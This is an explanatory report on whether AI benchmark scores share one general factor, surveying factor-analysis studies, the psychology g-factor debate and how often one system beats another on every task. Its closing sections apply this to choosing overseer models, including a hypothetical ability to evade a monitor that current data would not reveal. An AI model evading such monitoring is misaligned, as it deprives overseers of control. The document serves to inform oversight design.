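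Parallel analysis can miss real abilities. The invented table has two underlying abilities, but its second eigenvalue is 0.8. With many models, the random eigenvalues are all close to 1, so the test keeps only one factor, and adding more models would not change that. Yet the rejected dimension helps explain the mathematics scores. A plain average of the other three scores accounts for 49 percent of the variation in mathematics, and giving coding its own, larger weight raises that to 66 percent. Models can therefore still differ systematically in what they are good at when the test finds one factor.

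### The studies of 2023 to 2025

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They settled on three factors using the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity. After rotation, they labelled the factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which explained 33, 31 and 17 percent of the variance respectively. They concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic".

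The result is fragile because it rests on so few models. The three-factor model scored 0.70 on one standard index of fit, for which psychologists conventionally require at least 0.90. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced a similar grouping of tasks. The correlations between the three factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, which is consistent with a general factor above them.

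The language-modelling factor is relevant to the dispute over pretraining loss because its main tasks measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Across these 29 models, it correlated at only 0.22 with reasoning, with a 95 percent interval from −0.14 to 0.53. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at prediction. The models are small by current standards, but in this sample their ranking by prediction was a poor guide to their ranking by reasoning.

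Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, got a different result from a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies until 591 remained. They assembled 12 tests to represent four abilities from the theory of human intelligence: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. The correlations between tests were all positive, from 0.35 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.73. The usual mean for human tests is 0.45 to 0.50.

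The four abilities did not appear as separate factors. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.814 on an index where 0.95 is acceptable. A two-factor model scored only 0.870 and gave an unstable solution. Ilić and Gignac then fitted a *bifactor* model, in which every test draws on a general factor and some tests also draw on a narrower one. Their model included a narrower factor for knowledge and reading and three links between pairs of similar tests, and its fit was acceptable. The general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. They caution that this figure may be inflated because their tests covered a narrower range than human test batteries do and included no spatial tasks.

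Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used PCA in 2024 for prediction. An ordinary scaling law forecasts a model's performance from the computing power used in training. Their *observational* scaling laws forecast it from the model's scores on other benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, sets out the method. They ran a PCA on the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks and kept three components, because three gave the best predictions. The first accounted for about 80 percent of the variance and the three together for 96.7 percent. Each model thus has a vector s of three values, and its expected score on a new task is

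σ(β · s + α)

where σ is the same S-shaped curve that the Epoch index uses, and β and α describe the task. Unlike the index, this formula lets tasks weight the components differently, so two models can come out in opposite orders on different tasks. Ruan and colleagues fitted it on weaker models and predicted the results of stronger ones more accurately than laws based on computing power or model size.

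In an Oxford thesis, Kearns examines *construct validity*, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The thesis uses results from 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles. Parallel analysis kept five factors, the largest of which accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tasks share. Models' scores on that factor rose with their number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Kearns suspects that this supposed general ability is largely a stand-in for model size.

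### Frontier models

The early samples consisted mainly of small or open models. Epoch AI has since compared 17 benchmarks that it tracks for leading systems. Every pair of benchmarks has at least five models in common, and the median rank correlation between pairs is 0.73. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it does not depend on how each benchmark spaces its scores. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's methods note swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake.) Mathematics results therefore predict coding results almost as well as one coding test predicts another.

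Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind its index, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and its weights are all positive and fairly similar in size. In a parallel analysis, the second component is borderline significant and the rest appear to be noise.

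The second component has positive weights on tests of operating a computer and doing office work, and negative weights on video understanding, visual prediction and the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. The author could not name the pattern until a colleague said it was Claude. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest all come from OpenAI. This pattern fits the differences between developers that Ho and colleagues noticed in the residuals of the index. Epoch AI considers it weak evidence that broad progress comes partly from separate investment in separate skills.

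Two analyses from 2026 use scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu 2026) analyzes a July 2026 snapshot of scores on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. The snapshot covers 421 configurations, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two, but only 96 have scores on all 12 benchmarks. Among those 96, the mean rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.79, and the first principal component accounts for 79.4 percent of the variance. Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis both retain one factor. The professional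 benchmarks do not form a separate factor.

### Whether reasoning models weakened the factor

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. The main evidence comes from four benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics, MATH for competition mathematics and HumanEval for coding. The first component accounts for 92 percent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 80 percent among seven models from the next six months. Among later models, from the period when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 appeared, it accounts for 64 percent, and the second component passes Kaiser's rule.

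That last period contains only four models, too few for parallel analysis. Krakauer presents the second factor there as suggestive and calls for more data. In the shuffling test with seven models on the same four benchmarks, the first component explains 64 percent or more of the variance about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. The 64 percent result is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none.

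A comparison on five benchmarks is somewhat better, because it has seven models in each of the two middle periods. The first component's share of the variance falls from 92 to 77 percent, and both figures are well above chance. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers moving away from a shared recipe towards specialised designs. A change-point test also places a shift in early 2024, but Krakauer warns that the test cannot distinguish a change in structure from the general trend over time. Ceilings could also explain part of the fall, because leading models' scores bunch together near a benchmark's maximum, where small chance differences decide their order.

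The 2026 analyses are evidence that the general factor has not collapsed. Haznitrama and colleagues and Zhu both used current benchmarks and samples in which reasoning models are common, and their first dimensions still account for 75 and 79 percent of the variance, respectively. Reasoning models may have weakened the pattern for a while on older tests, but the same systems still tend to lead on most benchmarks.

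### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Systems | Benchmarks or tasks | Largest dimension | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of variance, after rotation | 3 (Hull method) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% of variance | 1 general and 1 narrower (model fit) |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% of variance | 3 (best prediction) |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance | 5 (parallel analysis) |
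| Epoch AI | models with 8 or more scores | created since 2023 | about half of variance | 1, with a borderline second (parallel analysis) |
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | 90% of variance | 1 (parallel analysis) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of variance | 1 (parallel analysis) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% of variance | 1 (parallel analysis) |

Benchmark scores correlate more strongly when the sample mixes very weak and very strong models, because almost any test will put GPT-2 below a current model. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which run from a 2019 model to Claude Opus 4.5 and so tend to correlate highly with other benchmarks that span many years. The reading benchmark Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its scores may correlate less with those of other tests.

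Researchers can remove part of this effect statistically. When Kearns controlled for model size, the mean correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from the five-benchmark data, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu did the same using release dates, and in a version with three factors, the largest factor's share of common variance fell by 14.9 points from 74.5 percent. Zhu adds that the time trend contains real progress, so removing it does not reveal a truer general factor. The adjusted result measures only how far models from the same period differ along a single line. That is often what matters for oversight, since a developer choosing an overseer will usually be comparing recent models.

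**The battery.** A factor is "general" only relative to the battery of tests behind it, as dominance is, because tests that resemble each other produce a strong factor almost automatically. Several of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from the same exam collection, and their three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or more. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a first component that explains 95.25 percent of the variance, but for 10 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) finds a single creativity factor that explains 81.5 percent of the variance across 83 models and six creative domains. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) finds one factor behind eight tasks in Danish.

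Unusual tests can correlate only weakly with the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten or fewer models a version of Raven's matrices, a visual puzzle from human intelligence testing. Results on the image version had a correlation of just 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. The sample is too small to show that the two are unrelated, but the result does show that a new benchmark won't necessarily load highly on the general factor just because familiar ones do.

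Scores on agent benchmarks, in which models carry out long tasks with tools, also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers 54 of these benchmarks. Across all 16 combinations of model and scaffold, the first component accounts for 67.1 percent of the variance and the second for 10.1 percent. Among the eight combinations that share a scaffold, the first component is larger and the second smaller, so the paper interprets the second as an effect of scaffolds. A study that varies both the model and the scaffold may therefore report an extra "ability" that partly reflects the scaffold.

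**Missing scores.** Like averages, ordinary PCA and factor analysis need a complete table of scores, which evaluators rarely have. Epoch AI fills each gap using the five most similar models, which tends to extend the pattern in the known scores. In one of its analyses of agent benchmarks, *Messier* (2026) instead gives a model the average rank wherever a result is missing, so a very strong model looks mediocre on every test it has not taken. This weakens the correlations, and the first component accounts for only 25.0 to 33.5 percent of the variance. In the same paper's analysis of five broad groups of benchmarks, which covers 55 models, the first component accounts for 54.8 percent.

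Dropping incomplete rows avoids invented scores but changes the sample. Zhu loses more than three quarters of the configurations this way and says the findings apply only to the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks and could fill only 23.3 percent of the table. When they hid some known scores and predicted them from the others, using two dimensions gave the smallest errors. In the largest blocks without gaps, two dimensions also accounted for more than 90 percent of the variance. But those blocks contain popular models on popular benchmarks, where developers have the most reason to do well on everything.

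Kearns reports that the dominant factor disappears when the analysis accounts for model size and assumes an S-shaped relation between ability and scores. Two large factors replace it, with 41 and 36 percent of the shared variance. Kearns reads this as support for treating size separately. However, assuming the S-shaped relation alone, without accounting for size, gives almost the same result, 41 and 37 percent, so rescaling the scores this way seems to account for most of the change. Rescaling can change the number of large factors as well as the order of averages.

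The number of factors found depends on the sample size and on the rule for keeping factors. Parallel analysis becomes more permissive as the sample grows, because chance has less influence. By a rough calculation, the largest eigenvalue that random scores produce is about 1.6 for 96 models on 12 benchmarks, but only about 1.1 for 4,395 models on 19. Some of the factors that Kearns kept might not have survived in a sample as small as Zhu's. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues that used Kaiser's rule and a threshold for total variance, and found eight factors in 60 models on 44 benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor accounts for almost 70 percent of the variance, but parallel analysis supports keeping three, which is the number the paper uses.

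Zhu also tested whether the rejected factors are useful. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time, estimated the factors from the other 11, and used them to predict the hidden scores of models not used in the fitting. With the linear methods that predicted best, three factors did better than one, both for the professional benchmarks and for the other eight. Two, four and five factors also did better than one. The gain was small. For the professional benchmarks, the average squared error fell by 0.037, on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1, with a 95 percent interval from 0.019 to 0.055. With methods based on decision trees, one factor did better, perhaps because these methods need more than 96 cases to use the extra factors.

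## Why benchmark scores rise together: the g-factor debate

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. One underlying ability could drive all the scores, or developers could be improving many separate skills at once. Both would produce much the same correlations, so the general factor in benchmark scores doesn't explain why the scores rise together. Psychologists have argued over the same question about people since 1904, and most arguments about AI models are versions of theirs.

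### Spearman's single cause

Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's rankings in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and their ability to tell apart notes of nearly the same pitch. Every pair correlated positively, from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for music and pitch. He concluded in 1904 that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw, in different amounts, on one "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He also concluded that each activity had a component it shared with no other.

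This theory can be tested against data. Any four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. If a single factor produces all the correlations, multiplying the correlation in one pair by the correlation in the other should give the same answer each way, since each answer is the product of the same four loadings. For Spearman's four school subjects, the three products are close, at 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. Larger and more varied data sets later departed from this pattern by more than chance allows, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). Psychologists responded by adding narrower factors for groups of similar tests, but kept *g* as the largest.

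### Many small abilities

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that Spearman's pattern can appear when no general factor exists. Thomson used dice in place of abilities. The score on each of ten imaginary tests was the total of a set of dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none counted towards more than five. Thomson and some students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys, and the scores passed Spearman's check for a general factor.

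The correlation between two such tests depends only on how many dice they share. If one test uses n dice, another uses m, and they have k in common, the expected correlation is k / √(nm). The same rule applies to abilities that are independent of each other and vary equally. Suppose that six such abilities, numbered 1 to 6, determine AI models' scores on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Abilities it uses |
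|---|---|
| Coding | 1, 2, 3 |
| Mathematics | 1, 4, 5 |
| Translation | 2, 4, 6 |
| Summarising | 3, 5, 6 |

In this example, six independent abilities determine the scores on four benchmarks. Each score is the sum of three abilities, and any two benchmarks share exactly one, so every pair correlates at 1 / √(3 × 3), or one third. The first principal component weights all four benchmarks equally and accounts for half the variance. A single factor with a loading of 0.58 on every benchmark reproduces all the correlations exactly, even though no ability affects more than two benchmarks.

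The general factor in this example measures a model's overall ability, since the sum of the four scores is twice the total of the six abilities. But no single thing inside the model corresponds to it. If a developer improves ability 1 by one point, coding and mathematics each rise by a point, and translation and summarising don't change.

Shalizi ran a much larger version, with 11 tests drawing on 2,766 independent abilities. In the first run, one factor accounted for 48 percent of the variance in the scores of 1,000 simulated people, and the scores passed a standard statistical check for having only one factor. Over a thousand repetitions, that factor's share of the variance averaged 29 percent. Shalizi doesn't offer the model as a realistic theory of the mind. If anything, its scores fit a single factor too well, because scores from real intelligence tests fail the same check.

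Two more recent theories also don't assume a general ability. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed *mutualism*, in which abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. A larger vocabulary, for instance, makes it easier to learn to reason, and better reasoning makes it easier to learn new words. Each ability settles at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. Suppose three abilities have independent limits that vary equally between people, and each ability gains a quarter of the level of each of the other two. The finished abilities then correlate at 0.64, and the first component accounts for 76 percent of the variance.

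According to *process overlap theory*, which Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway published in 2016, mental tests correlate because most of them need some of the same general-purpose processes, such as controlling attention and keeping information in mind. Most also need processes particular to the kind of test. Unlike Thomson's dice, the processes don't simply add up, because a weakness in one can hold back performance even when the others are strong.

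### A summary or a cause

Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of *g* that are easy to confuse. *Psychometric g* is the first component or factor that analysts calculate from a table of scores. *Psychological g* is a mental capacity that makes the scores correlate. Thomson, the mutualists and the process-overlap theorists all accept some form of psychometric *g* but reject psychological *g*.

A factor can be a useful summary without being a cause. Shalizi analysed ten features of cars, including price, engine size, weight and turning circle. The largest factor amounted to a car's size. It describes the cars well, but that is no reason to think a hidden quantity makes cars both heavy and expensive.

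Shalizi's main argument is that finding a general factor tells us almost nothing beyond the fact that the tests correlate positively. If all the tests correlate positively with each other, a theorem of linear algebra guarantees that the largest component has positive weights on every test. This component also tends to explain a large share of the variance, even when the positive correlations are random, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this. When Shalizi generated tables of random positive correlations for five tests, a single factor accounted for 47 percent of the variance on average.

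For AI benchmarks too, a large first principal component mostly reflects the correlations between tests. If n tests all correlate at r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (n − 1)r) / n, which is 81 percent for 12 tests that correlate at 0.79. Zhu's 12 benchmarks had a mean correlation of 0.79 and a first component of 79 percent, close to the formula's result. The strong correlations are a real finding about AI models, but calling them a general factor does not explain them.

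*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), one of several replies from defenders of *g*, argues that Thomson's small abilities are just general ability cut into pieces. In Thomson's later version of the theory, each test draws at random on a large common pool of abilities. If two tests use fractions p and q of the pool, they correlate on average at √(pq), which is the product of two loadings, √p and √q, as in Spearman's theory. Tredoux concludes that the general factor comes from assuming a pool of abilities that can contribute to any test, rather than from chance, which was Thomson's explanation.

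This is a fair criticism of Thomson's appeal to chance. It is weaker against the dice experiment of 1916 or the six-ability example, where no ability contributes to every test. Even in the later version, the pieces of the pool can change separately. Calling the pool "general ability" or "many abilities" doesn't change the correlations, but the distinction matters a great deal for predicting what happens when one piece improves.

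Another reply is that *g* predicts more than test scores. Krakauer cites evidence that it strongly predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. But a good summary can also predict such outcomes. Shalizi suggests that a score combining intelligence, physical fitness and good looks would probably predict success in life even better, and it would be absurd to treat that score as a single cause.

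Shalizi also suspects that the correlations are partly circular, because psychologists accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with existing ones. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a response by the writer Dalliard, argues that if this were so, a battery designed to measure several independent abilities should show many zero or negative correlations and should not correlate highly with traditional tests. But Krakauer cites a 2004 study by Wendy Johnson and colleagues in which general factors from independently built batteries correlated above 0.95.

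The agreement between batteries is good evidence that *g* is not an accident of one set of tests, but weaker evidence for a single cause, because Thomson's theory also predicts it. If two batteries of 20 tests draw on the same pool, and each test uses a random half of it, the two total scores should correlate at about 0.95. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *g a statistical myth* says that Shalizi and Dalliard seem to be talking past each other. On this point they are, because Dalliard defends *g* as a stable and useful measurement, while Shalizi denies that the measurement identifies what produces the scores.

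Thomson concluded from his dice experiment that correlations of this kind could not settle whether general ability exists. He did not claim to have shown that it was a fiction. Psychologists have had trouble finding evidence beyond correlations because they can't create people with chosen abilities. AI developers can train one copy of a model on something and compare it with a copy they left alone.

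### What could make AI scores correlate

Correlations between benchmark scores come from differences between models, so a feature that every model shares can't produce them by itself. Nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture and learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Krakauer suggests that the shared text may contribute to the correlations. These similarities matter indirectly, because models built alike tend to improve in the same ways when developers give them more data or computing power.

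*Scale* does differ between models, and developers can change it, which makes it a plausible common cause. Across 577 models, Ilić and Gignac found that the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor but only 0.11 with the narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. But scale is a resource, not an ability. Shalizi describes a human parallel in which verbal, spatial and problem-solving skills are entirely separate but still correlate because nutrition, illness and stress affect all three, so the general factor would measure the quality of people's upbringing.

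Release date can produce a correlation even between unrelated skills. Suppose that, among models of the same generation, translation and coding scores are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 5 points. The older generation averages 30 on both benchmarks, and the newer one averages 70. In a sample with equal numbers from both generations, the correlation is 0.94, because the gap between the generations is much larger than the differences within them.

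Spearman faced a similar problem with age. In one group, people with sharper senses appeared to be less intelligent, with a correlation of −0.39. Age was related to the two qualities in opposite directions, and removing its influence turned the figure into +0.41. The formula for removing a third variable a from the correlation between x and y is

(r_xy − r_xa r_ya) / √((1 − r_xa²)(1 − r_ya²))

In the example of the two generations, each skill correlates at 0.97 with generation, and the formula brings the 0.94 back to zero.

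Krakauer removed the trend over time from real benchmark scores in a similar way, by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's rise. Release date alone accounted for between 47 percent (on GSM8K, a school mathematics test) and 72 percent (on GPQA Diamond, a science test) of the variation in scores. After the correction, all ten correlations between the five benchmarks were still positive, with a mean of 0.71. Release date therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't create all of it. Differences in scale could explain some of the rest, since developers often release large and small models on the same day.

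*Test length* also makes the correlations stronger. Chance errors in scoring weaken the correlation between any two tests, and longer tests reduce the effect of those errors. Ilić and Gignac's benchmarks were so long that their median reliability was 0.97, where 1 means no chance error, compared with perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 for tests of people in practice. The usual correction for chance error divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. It would raise the average correlation from 0.45–0.50 to about 0.6 for people, and from 0.73 to about 0.75 for the models. So AI models appear to have a stronger general factor than people partly because their tests measure more precisely. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six tests with 52 items or fewer, the mean correlation among the models fell from 0.73 to 0.63.

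### One ability or many investments

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis of "Claudiness", describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and improving each one takes entirely separate work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

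A shared budget is enough to make skills correlate strongly, even if work on one skill does nothing to improve another. If the amount a developer spends determines 80 percent of the variance in each skill, and the rest is independent luck, any two skills will correlate at 0.8.

The history of AI has examples of both patterns. AlphaGo was better than any person at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if every skill improved together. But as Burnham concedes, such training may also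 improve other skills.

Krakauer offers a different kind of evidence for separate abilities. After subtracting the general component from scores on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24, and interprets this as a trade-off between abilities. But the subtraction would produce roughly this result even without a trade-off. It removes a nearly equal-weighted sum from the five scores, so the remainders must add up to almost zero, and five quantities of equal variance that add up to zero have a mean correlation of exactly −0.25.

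The individual pairs are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond remained positively correlated at 0.59, and school mathematics and coding at 0.53, which suggests two groups of related skills. These groups may not be stable, because when Krakauer analysed two successive periods separately, the correlation between competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13. Each period had only seven models, so the size of the change is very uncertain, but a change would be expected if the pattern depended on the methods developers were using at the time.

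Ilić and Gignac also ask whether the general factor in AI models reflects intelligence, which they define as the capacity to complete novel tasks, or achievement, which they define as expertise that comes from training on similar material. They call their factor "artificial general ability" to avoid choosing between the two. The psychologist Douglas Detterman raised the same issue in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, for which IBM had specifically prepared it. He proposed a challenge with two levels, both using new intelligence tests. Programmers could add data and algorithms to suit the tests at the easier level, but the machine would have to use what it already had at the harder one.

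Current models partly meet the harder standard, because developers know they should not train on the benchmarks. But Ilić and Gignac note that models often generalise poorly and make mistakes that people of modest ability would avoid, and they leave the question open. Answering it would not show which of Burnham's two worlds we are in, because a model's scores could all reflect achievement and still have a single cause, such as broad expertise from one enormous round of training.

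### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about models that evaluators have not yet compared or trained:

| Explanation | Models matched on date and compute | An unusual new task | Training on one skill alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general ability | Scores still correlate, unless compute fixes the ability | Scores follow the general factor | Everything improves, if training raises the general ability |
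| Many overlapping abilities | Scores correlate if the models differ in shared abilities | Scores follow the factor if the task uses familiar abilities | Tasks that share the trained abilities improve |
| Skills that help each other | Scores correlate if growth in one skill has helped others | Scores follow the factor if the task has links to other skills | Gains spread to linked skills |
| Separate skills, one budget | Correlations shrink, and vanish if budgets match too | Scores need not follow the factor | Only the trained skill improves |

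Comparing models of the same date and compute is the easiest of these tests, but a negative result would be hard to interpret. The correlations might disappear because the skills are separate, or because a single ability depends entirely on compute and so doesn't vary among the models compared. If the correlations survived, something other than date and compute would have to explain them, though it might only be that some developers are better at everything.

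Burnham suggests testing models on an unusual task that was not in their training data and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when leading models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of tasks. And if every model scores near zero, the correlation will be low whichever explanation is right. The weak result that Haznitrama and colleagues found for a visual puzzle fits the contingent world, but it came from at most ten models.

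The most direct test is to train a model on a single skill and see whether its other skills change. Researchers could train one copy of a model on coding and another on an equal amount of neutral material, then compare them on mathematics, translation and other tasks. In the six-ability example, this comparison would reveal the illusion if the training raised only ability 1. The training has to be broad enough, though, because in Spearman's theory each test has a specific component. Drilling a model on one coding benchmark could therefore raise only its score on that benchmark, even if a general ability existed. That result would count against Burnham's strict version of the deep world but not against Spearman's theory.

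Shalizi has also suggested looking at the shape of the data instead of its correlations. Shalizi notes in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) that if a few factors produce the scores, then without chance error the scores would all lie on a flat surface with as many dimensions as there are factors, or on a straight line if there is only one. Thomson's many abilities impose no such limit. This method suits AI models better than people, because evaluators can remove most of the chance error by giving models thousands of items. It would not settle the matter alone, because Spearman's theory allows lasting strengths on individual tests, which would also pull scores off the line.

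### What depends on the answer for oversight

If a single ability drives performance, an improvement in any important skill should show up in a general index, and an overseer that scores higher on the index than the system it oversees should usually be better at the skill that matters. Neither inference is safe if the general factor only summarises how developers have divided their efforts so far, because they may divide those efforts differently in future.

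Suppose an overseer leads the system it supervises by 5 points on each of 12 benchmarks. The developer then trains the supervised system on one skill, such as finding security flaws, and raises that score by 24 points without changing the others. The system's average rises by only 2 points, so the overseer still leads by 3 on average, but it now trails by 19 on the trained skill. Past correlations would have made this gap look very unlikely, because no earlier developer had trained a model that way.

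Factor analysis can also miss an ability. The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate tasks by the abilities they demand, point out that an ability will not appear as a factor if nearly all the models in a sample have it or nearly all lack it, because it then explains almost none of the differences between them. If no current model can evade a monitor, factor analysis of current models will not detect that ability. It could become a separate factor in the next generation, and there would be no earlier data on whether it rises with general capability.

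A developer that changes its training priorities therefore needs to retest the overseer on the skills the new training targets, even if both systems' index values have barely changed.

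## How often one system is better at everything

When benchmark scores share a strong general factor, systems tend to rank in a similar order on every benchmark. But one system dominates another only if it scores no lower on any benchmark. A calculation with invented systems shows that most pairs can be incomparable even if one factor accounts for every correlation between tasks.

### Two systems picked at random

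Suppose scores on each of d tasks follow a bell curve with the same spread, and scores on any two tasks have correlation ρ. If we pick two systems at random and subtract the second's score from the first's on each task, the first system dominates if all d differences are positive, and the second if all are negative. These differences also follow a bell curve, and any two of them have correlation ρ.

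If ρ = 0, each task is an independent coin toss, so the chance that one of the two systems wins all d tasks is 2 × (1/2)^d, or 2^(1−d).

If ρ = 0.5, the chance is 2/(d + 1). If we draw d + 1 independent numbers from one bell curve and subtract the first from each of the others, the d results correlate with each other at 0.5, so they behave like the differences between the two systems. They are all positive when the first number is the smallest and all negative when it is the largest. Each case has a chance of 1/(d + 1).

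With two tasks, the chance that one system is better at both is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π for any ρ. This is twice the probability that two correlated quantities are both positive. *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima* (Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo, 2020) cites a formula by Sheppard for that probability.

Other cases need numerical calculation. Each difference has a shared part, which is the first system's lead on the general factor, and a part that belongs to that task alone. For any given value of the shared part, the tasks are independent and the first system has the same chance of winning each one, so its chance of winning all d is that chance to the power d. Averaging over the shared part, and doubling because either system may dominate, gives

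P(one system dominates) = 2 × E[Φ(Z√(ρ/(1 − ρ)))^d]

where Z is the shared part in standard deviations, E is the average over Z, and Φ(x) is the chance that a value from the standard bell curve falls below x. The table shows the results, with the first principal component's share of the variance for comparison.

| Correlation between tasks | First component's share (10 tasks) | One system dominates: 2 tasks | 10 tasks | 100 tasks |
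|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 0.2% | almost never |
| 0.5 | 55% | 67% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 77.5% | 77% | 40% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 86% | 61% | 41% |

The 0.75 row is closest to real benchmarks, where Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. On ten such tasks, the first component accounts for more than three quarters of the variance, but 60 percent of pairs are incomparable. The correlation is probably lower among models released close together. If it were 0.5, 82 percent of pairs would be incomparable.

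Adding tasks to a test battery makes it less likely that one system is better at all of them, but the chance falls slowly when the correlation is high. Pinasco and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, it falls in proportion to d^(1 − 1/ρ), where d is the number of tasks and ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.75, the chance roughly halves each time the number of tasks grows eightfold.

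### Where the assumptions could fail

Real benchmarks do not all correlate equally with one another, and the average correlation does not determine how often one system dominates. Three invented batteries of ten tasks all have an average correlation of about 0.72. In the first, every pair of tasks correlates at 0.72, and one system dominates 37 percent of the time. In the second, the tasks form two groups of five, with perfect correlation inside each group and a correlation of 0.5 between groups. This battery behaves like two tasks, and one system dominates 67 percent of the time. In the third, nine tasks correlate at 0.9 and the tenth is unrelated to the rest. One system dominates only 31 percent of the time, because a system that wins the first nine tasks has an even chance of losing the tenth.

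Scores may not follow a bell curve either. A developer that trains heavily for one skill can produce a gap on that skill far larger than the curve would predict. Score ceilings can hide gaps. If two systems both score 100 percent on a benchmark, that benchmark can't prevent one from dominating the other, though a harder version might.

The result also depends on what counts as one task. A coding benchmark with 500 problems is one task if evaluators compare total scores. If they treat each problem as a task, system A dominates system B only if it solves every problem B solves and at least one more.

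### The size of the lead

The table mixes pairs that are far apart with pairs that are close together. Suppose instead that A's lead over B on each task is δ plus a task-specific difference, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. A wins a given task with probability Φ(δ/s), so it wins all d tasks with probability Φ(δ/s)^d.

| Average lead divided by spread (δ/s) | A wins a given task | A wins all 10 | A wins all 100 |
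|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 18% | almost never |
| 2 | 98% | 79% | 10% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% | 87% |

Across ten tasks, one system is usually better at all of them if its lead is large, but usually not if its lead is small. In a chain of overseers where each is only slightly weaker than the next, every lead is small. At a correlation of 0.75, half of all random pairs have a lead less than about 1.2 times the spread.

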